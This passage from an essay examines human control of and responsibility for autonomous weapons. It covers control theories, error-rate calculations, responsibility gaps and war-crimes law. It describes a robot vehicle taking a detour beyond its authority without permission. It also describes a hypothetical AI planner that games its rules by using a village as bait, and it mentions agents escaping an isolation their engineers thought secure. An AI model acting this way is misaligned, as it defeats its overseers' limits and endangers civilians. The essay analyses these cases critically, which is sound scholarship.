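| Roff and Moyes | Probably fail | Probably fail, because nobody orders each attack | Probably pass as a single attack |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Fail on tracking | Depends on whether the supervisor sees the clinic in time | Pass if little can change before impact |
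| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Fail | Fail, because they reserve the veto for defence against objects | Pass |

The theories agree about the column but disagree about the box, largely because they differ over what a person has to control. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, whose view Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss, defines control in terms of particular outcomes. In his view, a person controls an outcome if she can give an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and it wouldn't happen without that order.

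By this definition, our commander controls whether munitions search for air-defence vehicles in the box that afternoon, but not whether one of them hits the launcher beside the clinic. She could prevent that strike by not launching, but no order of hers would reliably bring it about. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that even for outcomes she can control, she has to know that the real battlefield resembles the one she planned for. She should be less confident of that if the area is crowded or changing quickly.

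### Wood's case for control before launch

Wood gives the most developed argument that people can control a weapon with no human in or on the loop. He thinks requiring control over each attack would in effect ban such weapons. It would outlaw missile defences that have caused little controversy in decades of use, and perhaps also bombs that scatter warheads over several targets, since nobody can foresee what each warhead will encounter. Control over weapons has never required such detailed foresight. A soldier who throws a grenade controls it, though he can't predict where the fragments will go.

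Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules for a weapon, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He thinks that control requires humans only in the policy loop, where they can limit what happens later in several ways.

The simplest limits on a weapon come from its hardware. A drone that carries one grenade can't bring down a large building, and one with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away. Commanders can also limit where and when a weapon operates. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration to distinguish tanks from cars, but can't distinguish them from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. A responsible commander would keep it away from building sites, or use it over farmland only at night, when tanks may still be out but farm machinery is not in use.

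She can also adjust the targeting settings, for example by raising the required confidence, loading a list of markings that the weapon must not attack, or requiring several sensors to agree. If radar and sound each mistook 10% of bulldozers for tanks, and their mistakes were independent, requiring both to agree would cut the error rate to 1%. But bulldozers are heavy, metallic and loud, so both sensors may well misidentify the same ones, and in the worst case the error rate would stay at 10%. A camera might add more protection than another microphone, because it would fail for different reasons.

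Wood calls a weapon that people use in this way "will-extending". If a soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in a grid square and sends a weapon that can do it, each strike carries out his will. Wood contrasts this with "will-offloading" systems, and his main example is software that recommends targets to a human. The human makes the final decision but sees the recommendation first, and may come to defer to it. Wood concludes that an analyst who approves a list of names can have less control than a commander whose weapon is completely out of contact. The Israeli officers' account of Lavender, if accurate, supports his conclusion.

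Wood replies to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven with the example of a thermostat. He sets his office to 72°F, forgetting that a visiting colleague will fall ill if the room is too cold for her. The thermostat doesn't respond to this reason for a warmer room, but Wood argues that he still controls it and is at fault for not thinking of her. He says international law likewise requires the people who use a weapon, not the weapon itself, to respond to moral reasons.

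The thermostat example is a good reply as long as the user could have anticipated the problem. Wood knew about his colleague and what the thermostat would do. Our commander may not know about the clinic, and the engineers may not know that their network recognises launchers by the tube on the roof. She won't know to keep a weapon away from bulldozers unless someone has discovered that it confuses them with tanks.

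Wood says that a weapon is under meaningful control if its users can reasonably foresee the outcomes and know how to narrow them. He assumes that the users are competent and act in good faith, and he excludes systems that keep learning in the field. Even by Wood's own standard, users lack meaningful control with respect to a serious weakness that nobody knows about. He would rather describe an unpredictable weapon as one that may be unlawful because it can't distinguish between targets. But the commander would still have to address the same problem under the law of distinction.

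Wood also sets a very low bar for meaningful control in places. He says that someone who fires a rifle blindly into the air has meaningful control of it and is using that control criminally. This standard has the advantage of leaving a person to blame, but it also means that a weapon can be under meaningful human control and still seriously endanger everyone nearby. Wood accepts that his argument is not a case for using autonomous weapons, and that other moral and legal principles may rule them out.

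### How much does a smaller box help?

A simple calculation roughly shows what constraints can achieve. Suppose there are two civilian vehicles per square kilometre, and the munitions together examine each vehicle once and wrongly attack at most 1% of them, the upper bound from the 300 clean tests.

The commander's box covers 100 square kilometres, so it contains 200 civilian vehicles. The expected number of wrongful attacks is at most 200 × 0.01 = 2. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful attack could be as high as 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%.

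Now suppose she has better intelligence and shrinks the box to 5 square kilometres. It contains ten civilian vehicles, so she should expect at most 0.1 wrongful attacks, and the chance of at least one falls below 10%. The software is the same, but the smaller box makes the raid twenty times safer for people in civilian vehicles.

Shortening the raid helps too if traffic is moving. Let *d* be the number of civilian vehicles per square kilometre at the start, *r* the number that arrive per square kilometre each hour, *A* the area, *T* the duration in hours and *p* the error rate. The expected number of wrongful attacks is then roughly

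*A* × (*d* + *rT*) × *p*

If one new vehicle arrives per square kilometre each hour, the large box exposes 400 vehicles over two hours, and the bound on expected wrongful attacks doubles to 4. The small box, open for only half an hour, exposes 12.5 vehicles on average, so its bound is 0.125. Amoroso and Tamburrini report that the Israeli Harpy NG can loiter for up to nine hours, so a limit on time can matter as much as a limit on area.

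This calculation is good support for Wood, but it depends heavily on its assumptions. Traffic isn't spread evenly, and the five square kilometres with the most launchers may include a busy road. Several munitions may scan the same car, and each could misidentify it. The calculation also covers only attacks on the wrong vehicle. It would not include, for example, four patients killed in a clinic when a munition correctly hits the launcher next door.

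The error rate, *p*, is the weakest assumption because it comes from tests under other conditions. The commander can choose *A* and *T*, and scouts can estimate *d* and *r*. If snow raises *p* to 30%, the expected number of wrongful attacks in the small box rises from 0.1 to three. If local farmers all drive a kind of truck that the software always mistakes for a launcher, all their trucks become targets. When *p* is unknown, the only firm limit on wrongful attacks is the number of civilian vehicles or the number of munitions, whichever is smaller. That limit is ten for the small box and twenty for the large one.

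The smaller box is still the better choice because it exposes one-twentieth as many civilian vehicles. As long as the error rate *p* is similar in both places, a commander who doesn't know its value can know that she has greatly reduced the risk, but not whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Reducing the area also makes the weapon less militarily useful. If ten launchers are spread evenly over the large box, the small box will contain one of them about half the time. To make the small box worthwhile, the commander has to know roughly where the launchers are. With that knowledge, she is close to choosing the targets herself, as Amoroso and Tamburrini wanted, and she benefits less from a weapon that can search on its own.

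### From human control to human command

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose giving up the term "meaningful human control", which they note the CCW's expert group has already replaced with "context-appropriate human judgement and control". They think the idea of control suits machines that need close management, and that armies should treat more capable machines as they treat junior officers.

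Hepworth and colleagues base their model on mission command, a practice that goes back to the Prussian army. The commander tells her subordinates what she wants to achieve and why, how much risk she accepts and which limits they must respect. They decide how to do it. Hepworth and colleagues argue that this suits war better than constant supervision, which slows everything down and depends on a radio link that the enemy will attack. They credit the term "meaningful human command" to Kate Devitt, who used it in 2023 for a more restrictive approach in which people write down in advance what a system may do in a range of situations, much as patients write instructions for their future medical care.

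They illustrate the idea with an invented story about an unarmed robot vehicle that carries a badly wounded soldier to surgery. It offers the commander three routes, and she chooses a partly hidden one. She tells it to put concealment before speed and to notify her with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey. At first it slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2 or 3% to the journey and is within its authority. Then it finds a fallen tree across the track, and the detour would add 7%. It messages the commander, detects that the message hasn't got through, and takes the detour anyway. She learns of the detour while it is under way and approves it, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

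Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as a success, and most people would probably want the vehicle to take it, since waiting might have killed the soldier. But the vehicle exceeded its authority without permission, and the commander approved too late to control the decision. If one of our munitions lost contact and followed a launcher 7% beyond the edge of the box, she might approve of that too when she heard about it. Or she might have drawn the edge there to protect a refugee camp on the other side. Waiting was dangerous in the story, whereas a munition that has lost contact can usually hold fire without harming civilians, although the enemy launcher may survive to shoot down an aircraft.

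The proposal also conflicts with Wood's, which calls for weapons with few options and narrow settings. Hepworth and colleagues say that a machine has to become more autonomous before anyone can command it in their sense, because it has to interpret the commander's intent and plan. Our munitions are too simple to do that. A machine that could do it would have many more ways to surprise its commander, and they say their approach doesn't try to predict its actions. They want designers to give it constraints and preferences that match the commander's, and commanders to learn its limits by training with it.

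Human mission command relies on trust between people who share an education and a way of life. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust is impossible with a machine, but they think justified confidence in the machine can take its place. Their story can't show that it would, because they chose the outcome themselves.

### Schwarz on judgement inside the system

Wood, like Hepworth and colleagues, pictures a person who forms a plan and a machine that carries it out. The political theorist Elke Schwarz rejects that picture in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, arguing that autonomous weapons change how people think about the decisions they are supposed to control. She sees the human as part of the system, not as someone outside it using it like a hammer.

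Drawing on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, she says that moral control requires people to understand themselves as moral agents, know enough to foresee the likely results, and make the decision by a process that is their own, free from undue influence. She then considers what happens to these conditions when AI takes over much of the work of finding targets.

The US Army's ATLAS program aims to let the crews of ground vehicles find, identify and engage targets three times faster than they can by hand. The Army stresses that a human decides whether to fire and that the software only presents a list of "objects of interest". Schwarz thinks this understates the software's influence. The crew choose from objects that the machine has already picked out, on a screen designed for speed, and they can't follow how the software made its selection.

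People in this position tend to rely on fast, automatic thinking. Schwarz cites Sharkey, who says such thinking ignores doubt, fits fragments into a familiar story and fails to consider what evidence is missing. She adds, following the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, that people easily attribute intentions and expertise to a machine whose workings they can't see. The software may then seem like the expert on what to attack, and operators may use their own moral judgement less and less.

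Schwarz is writing about systems that keep a human in the chain, so Wood could agree with much of this. Wood makes a similar complaint about software that recommends targets, and he wants commanders to do the thinking before launch, when there is time. But commanders increasingly use software to plan as well. Suppose a program combines satellite images and intercepted signals, marks fourteen probable launchers on a map, proposes a 10 km by 10 km box around them, and estimates that the risk to civilians is low. Our commander accepts the box, perhaps after moving one edge. The clinic isn't on the map, and nothing on the screen prompts her to ask whether one has opened recently.

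The commander has set the limits before launch, as Wood recommends, but she got them from planning software. In Wood's terms, the weapon extends her will, but the software has already shaped that will. So his distinction must depend on both the type of system and how she arrived at her plan, and an investigator may find the latter very hard to establish afterwards.

Experiments on automation bias support Schwarz's claim that people defer to machines too often, especially under pressure. It's harder to test her broader claim that technology shapes people's values and their sense of what a moral decision is. That claim may also apply too widely, since paper maps, radar and military training all shape what officers notice. A pilot who fires beyond visual range depends entirely on his instruments, but few people would say that he isn't making a decision.

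Technology can also direct attention toward civilians. A planning program could require the commander to check for new hospitals before it accepts a box, or show her the reasons against a strike before the reasons for it. The program would still influence her judgement, but it might improve it. Schwarz's argument seems most persuasive when the software works fast, doesn't show its reasoning and presents only one side. Under those conditions, adding a human or asking for a plan in advance may do little to restore control. An army could try having a second team plan the box without seeing the software's proposal, then comparing the two plans.

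### Weapons that find their own means

Constraints work reasonably well on a simple munition because it cannot look for ways around them, but a system that plans is harder to constrain. Suppose the commander gives an AI planner control of all twenty munitions, tells it to suppress the enemy's air defences in the box, and forbids it to attack anything within 500 metres of a clinic.

The planner might find that enemy radars switch on when drones fly low over a village. So it sends munitions over the rooftops to trigger the radars, and the enemy fires at them. Debris and stray missiles fall on the houses. The planner has followed its rules by staying inside its assigned area, attacking only air-defence vehicles and keeping away from clinics. No rule prohibited using a village as bait because nobody had thought of that tactic.

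The commander can add that rule for the next raid, but a list of forbidden means covers only those that someone has thought of. She could instead forbid harm to civilians in general terms. A general rule would cover the village, but it requires the planner to recognise what will harm civilians, which is the sort of judgement people already doubted it could make.

A safer approach is to specify the few things the planner may do and block everything else. For instance, it might be allowed to choose only the order in which munitions search six fixed corridors. This gives up much of the benefit of a planner, but it makes the system more like the simple munition, whose possible actions people can list.

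The limits also need something to enforce them. A rule that the planner itself must interpret and apply is the weakest kind, because the same flaw can affect both the plan and the check. A separate device is better, such as a small circuit that disarms the warhead outside certain coordinates and that the planner has no way to change. Arkin's ethical governor was an early proposal for a separate check. Roff and Moyes allow for something similar when they say that another system may intervene in time if events move too fast for a human. But a device like this depends on satellite positions, which an enemy can falsify. Engineers may also be wrong that the planner can't reach it, as OpenAI's staff were when they believed they had isolated their agents.

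Physical limits depend least on the software. A munition with fuel for 15 kilometres can't reach a town 50 kilometres away, whatever its planning software decides. Twenty munitions with small warheads can make at most twenty small strikes. These limits fail only if someone is wrong about the hardware, which is much easier to check than the behaviour of a neural network.

Such limits are effective only if they cover the whole system. If the planner can send target coordinates to an artillery battery that fires on request, a limit of twenty strikes no longer restricts how many targets it can attack. Removing the planner's radio would prevent this, but a supervisor could then no longer call off an attack. Designers could compromise with a receiver that accepts only a stop command, though an enemy who learned the command could use it to protect his launchers.

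Physical limits are also crude. A munition that can reach every launcher in its assigned area can also reach a clinic there, and a warhead that can destroy a truck will kill people in a waiting room. Limits on fuel and explosives restrict the total harm but don't direct it at the right target. The commander still relies for that on software and on rules that someone had to think of in advance.

If she can't trust those rules to hold, she should launch only if she could accept the worst the munitions are physically able to do. That may be a few wasted munitions far out at sea, with no civilian ships within range, but if the box contains a clinic, it is all twenty munitions hitting the clinic.

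## Is anyone morally responsible for a harm that nobody could foresee?

Many wrongful strikes will have an obvious culprit, such as a technician who loaded the wrong file or a commander who ignored a warning. Responsibility is harder to assign when there is no obvious culprit. Suppose one of the twenty munitions misidentifies an ice-cream van as a launcher and kills the driver, because nobody knew that its network recognises launchers by the tube on the roof. The engineers had tested the munition properly, and the commander had kept to the conditions they gave her. In the 2000s, the philosophers Andreas Matthias and Robert Sparrow argued that some machines would cause harms for which it would be unfair to blame anyone.

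### Matthias on machines that learn

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts with ordinary machines. An operator can learn from the manual what her machine will do, which gives her control over it and makes her responsible for using it. If a candle burns a house down in normal use, we blame the person who lit it, but if it explodes, we blame the manufacturer. In other cases we blame nobody and society bears the loss, as when a NASA technician is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and it falls into a hole.

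Matthias then imagines a Mars vehicle that learns which ground is easy to cross and avoids the rest. If this one falls into a hole, the operator can say that she gave no such command. The programmer can say that the learning method was sound and that the vehicle acted on experience it had gathered on Mars. The argument runs as follows:

1. We can fairly hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently.
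2. Some machines change their own rules of action while in use, so their makers and operators can't predict or prevent some of what they do.
3. The makers and operators therefore lack enough control over those actions.
4. Nobody else has more control than they do.
5. So nobody is responsible for those actions.

Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up such machines. Most of his examples are mild, such as a learning elevator system that leaves an executive waiting for half an hour and makes him miss a meeting. He explained that a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so those errors aren't product flaws in the usual sense.

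The twenty munitions don't strictly fit this description because they don't learn in flight. But Matthias also points out that engineers can't look up what a neural network has learned and can only test how it behaves. That limitation is enough to produce the strike on the van.

In a footnote, Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning elevators without a proper warning, but he treats this as separate from responsibility for the executive's wait. Much of the later debate is about whether responsibility for creating a risk is enough, or whether someone must also be responsible for the particular harm.

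### Sparrow on weapons that decide

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, considers a war crime. An aircraft with a sophisticated artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. It hasn't malfunctioned or misidentified them. It had reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human who did this would face trial. Sparrow argues:

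1. Fighting a war justly requires that we can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths in it, especially the deaths of civilians.
2. The programmer is not responsible for what an autonomous weapon chooses to do.
3. The commander is not responsible for it either.
4. The machine can't be responsible for anything.
5. There are no other plausible candidates.
6. So it is wrong to use such weapons in war.

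Sparrow's main reason for requiring that someone be responsible is respect. He writes that killing people when nobody will answer for the decision treats them "like vermin", and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He adds that without identifiable culprits nobody could prosecute war crimes, and wars would become worse. He accepts that accidents happen in war and that sometimes nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons that typically make it impossible to hold anyone responsible. He thinks anti-personnel mines are wrong partly for this reason.

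Sparrow argues that the programmer can say she warned the buyers that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, and that they accepted the risk. She also built the system to make its own choices, and Sparrow compares blaming her for them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commander seems a better candidate, because we hold officers responsible for shells that land off target. But unlike a shell, an autonomous weapon chooses its target, and Sparrow argues that the more that choice is really the weapon's own, the less fair it is to blame the officer who sent it.

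As for the machine, he thinks that we can hold someone responsible only if we can punish them, and that punishment requires someone who can suffer. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A ten-year-old with a rifle makes his own decisions, so the officer who armed him doesn't control each shot. Yet the boy is too young to bear full responsibility for a massacre. Sparrow thinks autonomous weapons would leave the same gap in responsibility, because they would be independent enough to make decisions in place of people but could not deserve blame for them.

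Most people would blame the officer severely. Sparrow can agree that arming children was terrible and still say that this differs from being guilty of the massacre. Matthias drew the same distinction with the elevators.

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a reply in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, rejects as incoherent the idea of a machine that makes genuine decisions but isn't responsible for them. If the machine doesn't really decide, the decisions must belong to the people who built and used it. Sparrow's best answer is the comparison to child soldiers, since children seem to make real decisions for which they aren't fully responsible.

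But the comparison with a child fits a machine with something like beliefs and values, which is the kind of machine Sparrow had in mind. He says that weapons which merely pursue their targets without immediate human control raise no ethical questions that other long-range weapons don't. A munition that matches images to a profile is much closer to a missile than to a child. Its maker and user may still be unable to foresee a mistake, but they can't say that the munition chose for itself.

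Sparrow also considered requiring human approval for each attack. He accepted that this would avoid the problem for a while, but expected that the military pressures that had led to the robots would also lead militaries to remove the human. In *Robots and respect* (2016), he was more sympathetic to autonomous targeting in restricted settings, though he still thought it morally troubling.

### Blame for taking the risk

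The most direct reply is that people who deploy a weapon are responsible for the risk they take. Miller argues that if commanders or politicians knew, or should have known, that a weapon's behaviour was unpredictable and might kill many people, they are morally responsible for those deaths if they occur. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share the responsibility.

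A driver who speeds through a village at night doesn't know whom he will hit, or whether he will hit anyone. If he kills a cyclist, we still blame him for the death. Our commander couldn't foresee the strike on the van, but she could foresee that a munition might hit some civilian vehicle. If she launched for a trivial reason, or next to a busy market, she is to blame in the same way as the driver.

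This reply works less well when the risk was reasonable. Suppose the launchers were about to shoot down a transport aircraft, every other way to stop them was more dangerous to civilians, and the commander took all the precautions she could. She was probably right to launch. Blaming her for the van driver's death would mean blaming her for a decision we think was correct. Similarly, a careful motorist who hits a child running into the road hasn't done wrong, though he may owe the family an explanation and help.

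So the reply shows who is to blame for reckless launches but leaves a responsibility gap for justified ones. That remaining gap supports Sparrow less than it may seem to. People who know very little about how a weapon will behave are reckless to release it near civilians, and they are to blame for what follows. If they know a great deal, wrongful deaths should be uncommon, and Sparrow already accepts that war includes some accidents without a culprit. To show that such weapons typically leave nobody responsible, he would have to find many cases in which people had good reason to trust a weapon that then regularly killed the wrong people.

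A network that recognises launchers by their tubes could be such a case. Engineers know that networks often have hidden flaws, but a warning that something may go wrong applies to almost any machine and gives the commander no particular reason to keep this weapon away from ice-cream vans. If all her army's weapons share the flaw, dozens of drivers could die before anyone had grounds to suspect it. Once there are grounds for suspicion, anyone who keeps using the software without fixing it is clearly to blame.

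### Setting a tolerable level of risk

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, philosophers who defend some autonomous weapons against Sparrow's objections, think the more important question is whether a weapon distributes the risks of war fairly. When engineers build a bridge, for example, a public authority sets a tolerable risk of collapse, and they build to that standard. The builders are to blame if the bridge is weaker than it should be, but if it meets the standard and a freak flood destroys it, perhaps nobody is.

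For weapons, this means that the government is responsible for the limit it sets, the manufacturer for meeting it, and the commander for using the weapon only in conditions where that limit holds.

A limit on the error rate is hard to apply to a single death, however. If the limit is one wrongful strike in a hundred, a weapon can meet it and still make a wrongful strike now and then, so the van driver's death doesn't show that anyone broke the rules. Over twenty raids, or 400 strikes, we would expect four wrongful strikes from a weapon at the limit. Twelve would be good evidence of a breach, because a weapon within the limit would make twelve or more less than one time in a thousand if its errors were independent. Investigators may have to wait for more people to die before they can tell whether the manufacturer was at fault.

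Sparrow could also object that the van driver's widow has learned only that her husband's death was within tolerance. Simpson and Müller can answer that she can demand an explanation from the official who set the limit, who is a person and should have reasons for it. That gives her accountability, but nobody to blame for the death itself. Simpson and Müller would accept this. The chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* similarly argues that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap and that such a gap isn't necessarily a problem.

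One weakness of the comparison with bridges is that people who use a bridge benefit from it and can often vote for the government that regulates it, while the van driver may live under the enemy's government. Simpson and Müller's emphasis on fairness helps here, because a government could require that the weapon endanger him less than soldiers on the same mission would. To enforce this, the government would need reliable error rates for the weapon and for soldiers in similar conditions.

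### Commanders don't fully control soldiers either

Johannes Himmelreich disputes the premise that commanders lack the control that responsibility requires. An officer can't control every movement of her soldiers, yet we hold her responsible for what she orders them to do. He argues that if such loose control is enough to make her responsible, it can also be enough when she commands machines.

When a soldier murders a prisoner against orders, though, the officer's lack of control doesn't create a responsibility gap, because we can blame the soldier. We can't blame a munition for a strike its commander didn't control. Himmelreich's argument gives us good reason to think the commander can be responsible for the raid, but it doesn't follow that she is responsible for every strike within it.

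Her responsibility depends largely on how closely a harm follows from her order. If the launcher beside the clinic were the only one in the box, her order would lead to that strike almost every time she gave it, and by Himmelreich's definition she would control the strike. Whether we should blame her would then depend on whether she ought to have known about the clinic. The strike on the ice-cream van, by contrast, happened because one munition flew past at the wrong moment, and the same order on another day might have harmed nobody.

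### Accepting responsibility in advance

Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever the weapons do, in exchange for the social prestige of a high office. Under their proposal, the person needs no other connection to the weapons' actions. We already expect something like this from ministers who resign over failures they didn't cause.

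Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard think this makes responsibility nominal and risks creating scapegoats. They propose a "moral gambit" instead. People who design, develop or deploy an autonomous weapon know that it may do something nobody predicted, but go ahead in the hope that it won't and accept moral responsibility if it does. They must accept it voluntarily, as individuals and with full information, so a superior can't order them to do so, and it can't be an automatic part of a job.

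Taddeo and Blanchard allow this only for non-lethal weapons, because using a lethal weapon would mean gambling with other people's lives. They argue that combatants may have given up their right not to be killed, but only on the condition that they aren't killed wantonly or because a machine happened to behave in a certain way. They classify weapons by purpose, so a weapon used to destroy equipment can count as non-lethal even if it may kill someone. Our munitions might therefore count as non-lethal when used against unoccupied radars, provided the commander had reduced the risk of deaths as far as possible, but not if she meant to kill the crews.

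One objection is that agreeing to take the blame doesn't make it fair. If I promise to take the blame for next week's weather, I am still not responsible for the rain. Taddeo and Blanchard can reply that the commander, unlike me, helps to cause the harm and could have refused to launch. This is a good reply, but it makes her acceptance of blame less important. We can blame her for taking an unreasonable risk whether or not she accepted the blame. If the risk was reasonable, her acceptance shows courage and concern for the victims, but not that she did anything wrong.

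An officer in wartime probably can't freely refuse, either. A ban on gambling with other people's lives also seems to forbid too much, since everyone who fires artillery near a town takes that gamble. Taddeo and Blanchard would need to show that the unpredictability of autonomous weapons is different in kind from that of artillery. This is harder to show for a simple munition used in a small area than for a machine that learns and plans.

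In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) ask for something more modest. They discuss civilian AI agents, such as one that handles a researcher's correspondence, and argue that the person who sets an agent's rules owes "strict moral answerability" for what it does. She must explain and justify herself even if she was not at fault, because she had an earlier chance to take precautions. She would also inspect what the agent did and revise its rules. For our commander, this would mean explaining to the van driver's family why she launched, what she knew about the software and what will change. This would give the family much of what Sparrow thinks they deserve without requiring her to claim guilt she doesn't have.

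### What remains when someone takes the blame

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue that there are four responsibility gaps and that Matthias described only one, which they call the culpability gap. Even if the commander accepts the blame for the strike on the van, and we agree that this is fair, the other three may stay open.

| Gap | What is missing | After the commander accepts the blame |
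|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person whom we can fairly blame | Closed |
| Moral accountability | People who understand their actions well enough to explain them to others | Open, because she can explain the launch but not why the munition chose the van |
| Public accountability | Officials who explain their decisions to the public | Open if the army keeps the logs and test results secret |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duties and are able and motivated to prevent harm | Open, and perhaps wider if the engineers can rely on her to take the blame |

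Better tools for inspecting networks might help with moral accountability, but they won't make a defence ministry publish anything. A parliamentary committee with access to secret files could improve public accountability even if nobody ever learns which features of the van the network responded to. Active responsibility depends on what people do before the strike, so training and proper testing matter more to it than any inquiry. Of the four, it probably matters most to future victims, because it is the only one mainly about preventing further deaths.

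### The moral crumple zone

People may also blame someone who doesn't deserve it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame when a complex system fails. This protects the system and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

In *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a critical review of research on drone swarms in disaster response, Anthony Longo warns that blame tends to fall on the operator nearest the system unless organisations assign accountability explicitly. This can happen when a principle such as human control turns into a procedure, and the procedure turns into a prompt on a screen. The operator keeps the formal responsibility but loses the practical chance to interrupt, disagree or interpret the situation differently. The review does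 not measure how common this is.

The supervisor of the twenty munitions would be easy to blame. In a fast raid, she never gets to look at nearly half of the proposed attacks. If the munitions attack unless she objects, the log of the strike on the van will show that the proposal appeared on her screen and that she did nothing. An inquiry that stops there will conclude that she was inattentive and miss the role of the planner who gave one person twenty munitions, and perhaps that of the official who approved the software.

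A moral crumple zone can hide a responsibility gap. If nobody deserves blame for the strike, people may find it easier to accuse the supervisor than to admit this. Accusing her can also protect someone who does deserve blame, which is the greater worry if her workload was impossible and her superiors knew it. Matthias has also come to look higher up, saying in an interview with The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

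Operators make mistakes, and the term shouldn't excuse all of them. A fair inquiry could ask whether a well-trained person with the same screen, information and time would probably have stopped the attack. If the supervisor had two minutes and a clear picture of an ice-cream van, it is reasonable to blame her.

### The Accountability Horizon theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to prove that accountability becomes impossible when AI agents are autonomous enough. They treat responsibility for a type of outcome as a whole that we divide among the people and AI agents involved, and they set four axioms for doing so:

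- **Attributability.** Someone has a share only if their action affected the chance of the outcome.
- **Foreseeability bound.** Nobody's share is larger than the probability they could have given the outcome, based on what they did and knew.
- **Non-vacuity.** At least one share is larger than some minimum.
- **Completeness.** The shares add up to 1.

The theorem is about groups that contain a feedback loop, in which humans and AI agents respond to one another. Tibebu and Shemtaga measure an agent's autonomy by multiplying how much of its behaviour falls outside what a human would approve by how much of what it believes is independent of its supervisor's beliefs. Λ is the lowest autonomy score of any AI agent in such a loop, and *n* is the number of humans and AI agents in the smallest loop.

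They argue that for some outcomes, nobody in the loop can predict the result with a probability above 1 − Λ, and nobody outside it has any effect. By the foreseeability bound, the shares then add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ). This is less than 1, and so breaks the completeness axiom, whenever

Λ > 1 − 1/*n*

For a loop of one supervisor and one AI controller, the threshold is 0.5. If the controller scores 0.8 on behaviour and 0.9 on beliefs, Λ is 0.72. The two shares can then total at most 2 × 0.28 = 0.56, which leaves at least 44% of the responsibility with nobody. The contradiction doesn't depend on the non-vacuity axiom. Tibebu and Shemtaga checked the result on 3,000 simulated groups, but they acknowledge that this tests only the model's internal consistency, not whether it describes real systems.

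The axioms fit a military chain of command badly, mainly because of the foreseeability bound. If the speeding driver had a one in a thousand chance of killing someone, his share of the responsibility for the cyclist's death could be at most 0.1%. Almost all of the responsibility would be unassigned, even though no AI was involved. The low probability would in effect excuse him, but nearly everyone would say that he is fully to blame, because he could foresee the risk and had no good reason to take it.

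The completeness axiom is doubtful too, because responsibility isn't a fixed amount. An officer who orders a massacre and a soldier who willingly carries it out can both be fully responsible.

Tibebu and Shemtaga also let AI agents hold shares of responsibility. In one of their examples, two medical programs and a doctor form a loop that stays below the threshold, so all the axioms can hold, but only if the programs bear some of the responsibility. Governments at the CCW have ruled this out for weapons. If only humans can hold shares, a lone supervisor must bear all the responsibility, and the formula allows this only if the machine has no autonomy.

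The loop condition also gives odd results. Munitions without a radio link don't respond to anyone after launch, so there is no loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga regard arrangements without a loop as governable at any level of autonomy. Adding a supervisor whose decisions the munitions respond to creates a loop and may push the system over the threshold. An enemy who jammed the link could therefore make the commander's army more accountable by this measure.

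The claim that nobody can predict the outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ is also questionable. Our commander may not know how her munitions choose among vehicles and still be 99% sure that they will destroy at least one.

Tibebu and Shemtaga identify a real difficulty for armies in which planners, software and officers constantly adjust to one another. If each person answers only for what he or she could individually predict, there may be harms that no one answers for. They note that the contradiction disappears if it is enough that the group as a whole caused the outcome. An army could also hold its members to separate duties, such as testing the software on unusual vans or keeping the supervisor's workload manageable, without first dividing responsibility for each death into shares.

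## Who can be held to account in law?

The widow of the ice-cream van's driver wants someone to answer for his death. She might look to the commander who launched the munitions, the commander's superiors, the companies that built the munitions or the state that sent them. Each case would need different proof under a different body of law, but the facts would be the same. The software's hidden reliance on roof tubes caused the strike, and neither the engineers nor the commander had been careless.

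### The commander who launched

To convict the commander of a war crime, a prosecutor would have to prove what she did and that she had a guilty state of mind, called the mental element. Two crimes in the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), might apply. The first is intentionally directing an attack against civilians, the obvious charge for the van. The second is launching an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. This charge fits the clinic better because the launcher beside it was a lawful target.

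The statute's general rule requires intent and knowledge. A person intends a result if she means to cause it or is aware that it will happen "in the ordinary course of events". In 2009, ICC judges in the case of the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba took that phrase to mean that the result must be virtually certain. They held that recklessness, which roughly means knowing of a serious risk and taking it without good reason, was not enough.

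Our commander aimed at launchers. At a 1% error rate, most raids of twenty munitions would include no wrongful strike, so she was far from virtually certain of one. A prosecutor would have a better case if the commander had released the munitions over a busy road, where nearly every raid could be expected to include an error. Even then, her lawyers could argue that she directed the attack at launchers and that the errors were the opposite of what she wanted.

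Other courts have accepted less than intent. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects civilians in war, makes it a grave breach to attack them "wilfully". The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried Stanislav Galić, the Bosnian Serb general whose forces shelled and sniped at Sarajevo, and held that "wilfully" includes recklessness but not mere negligence.

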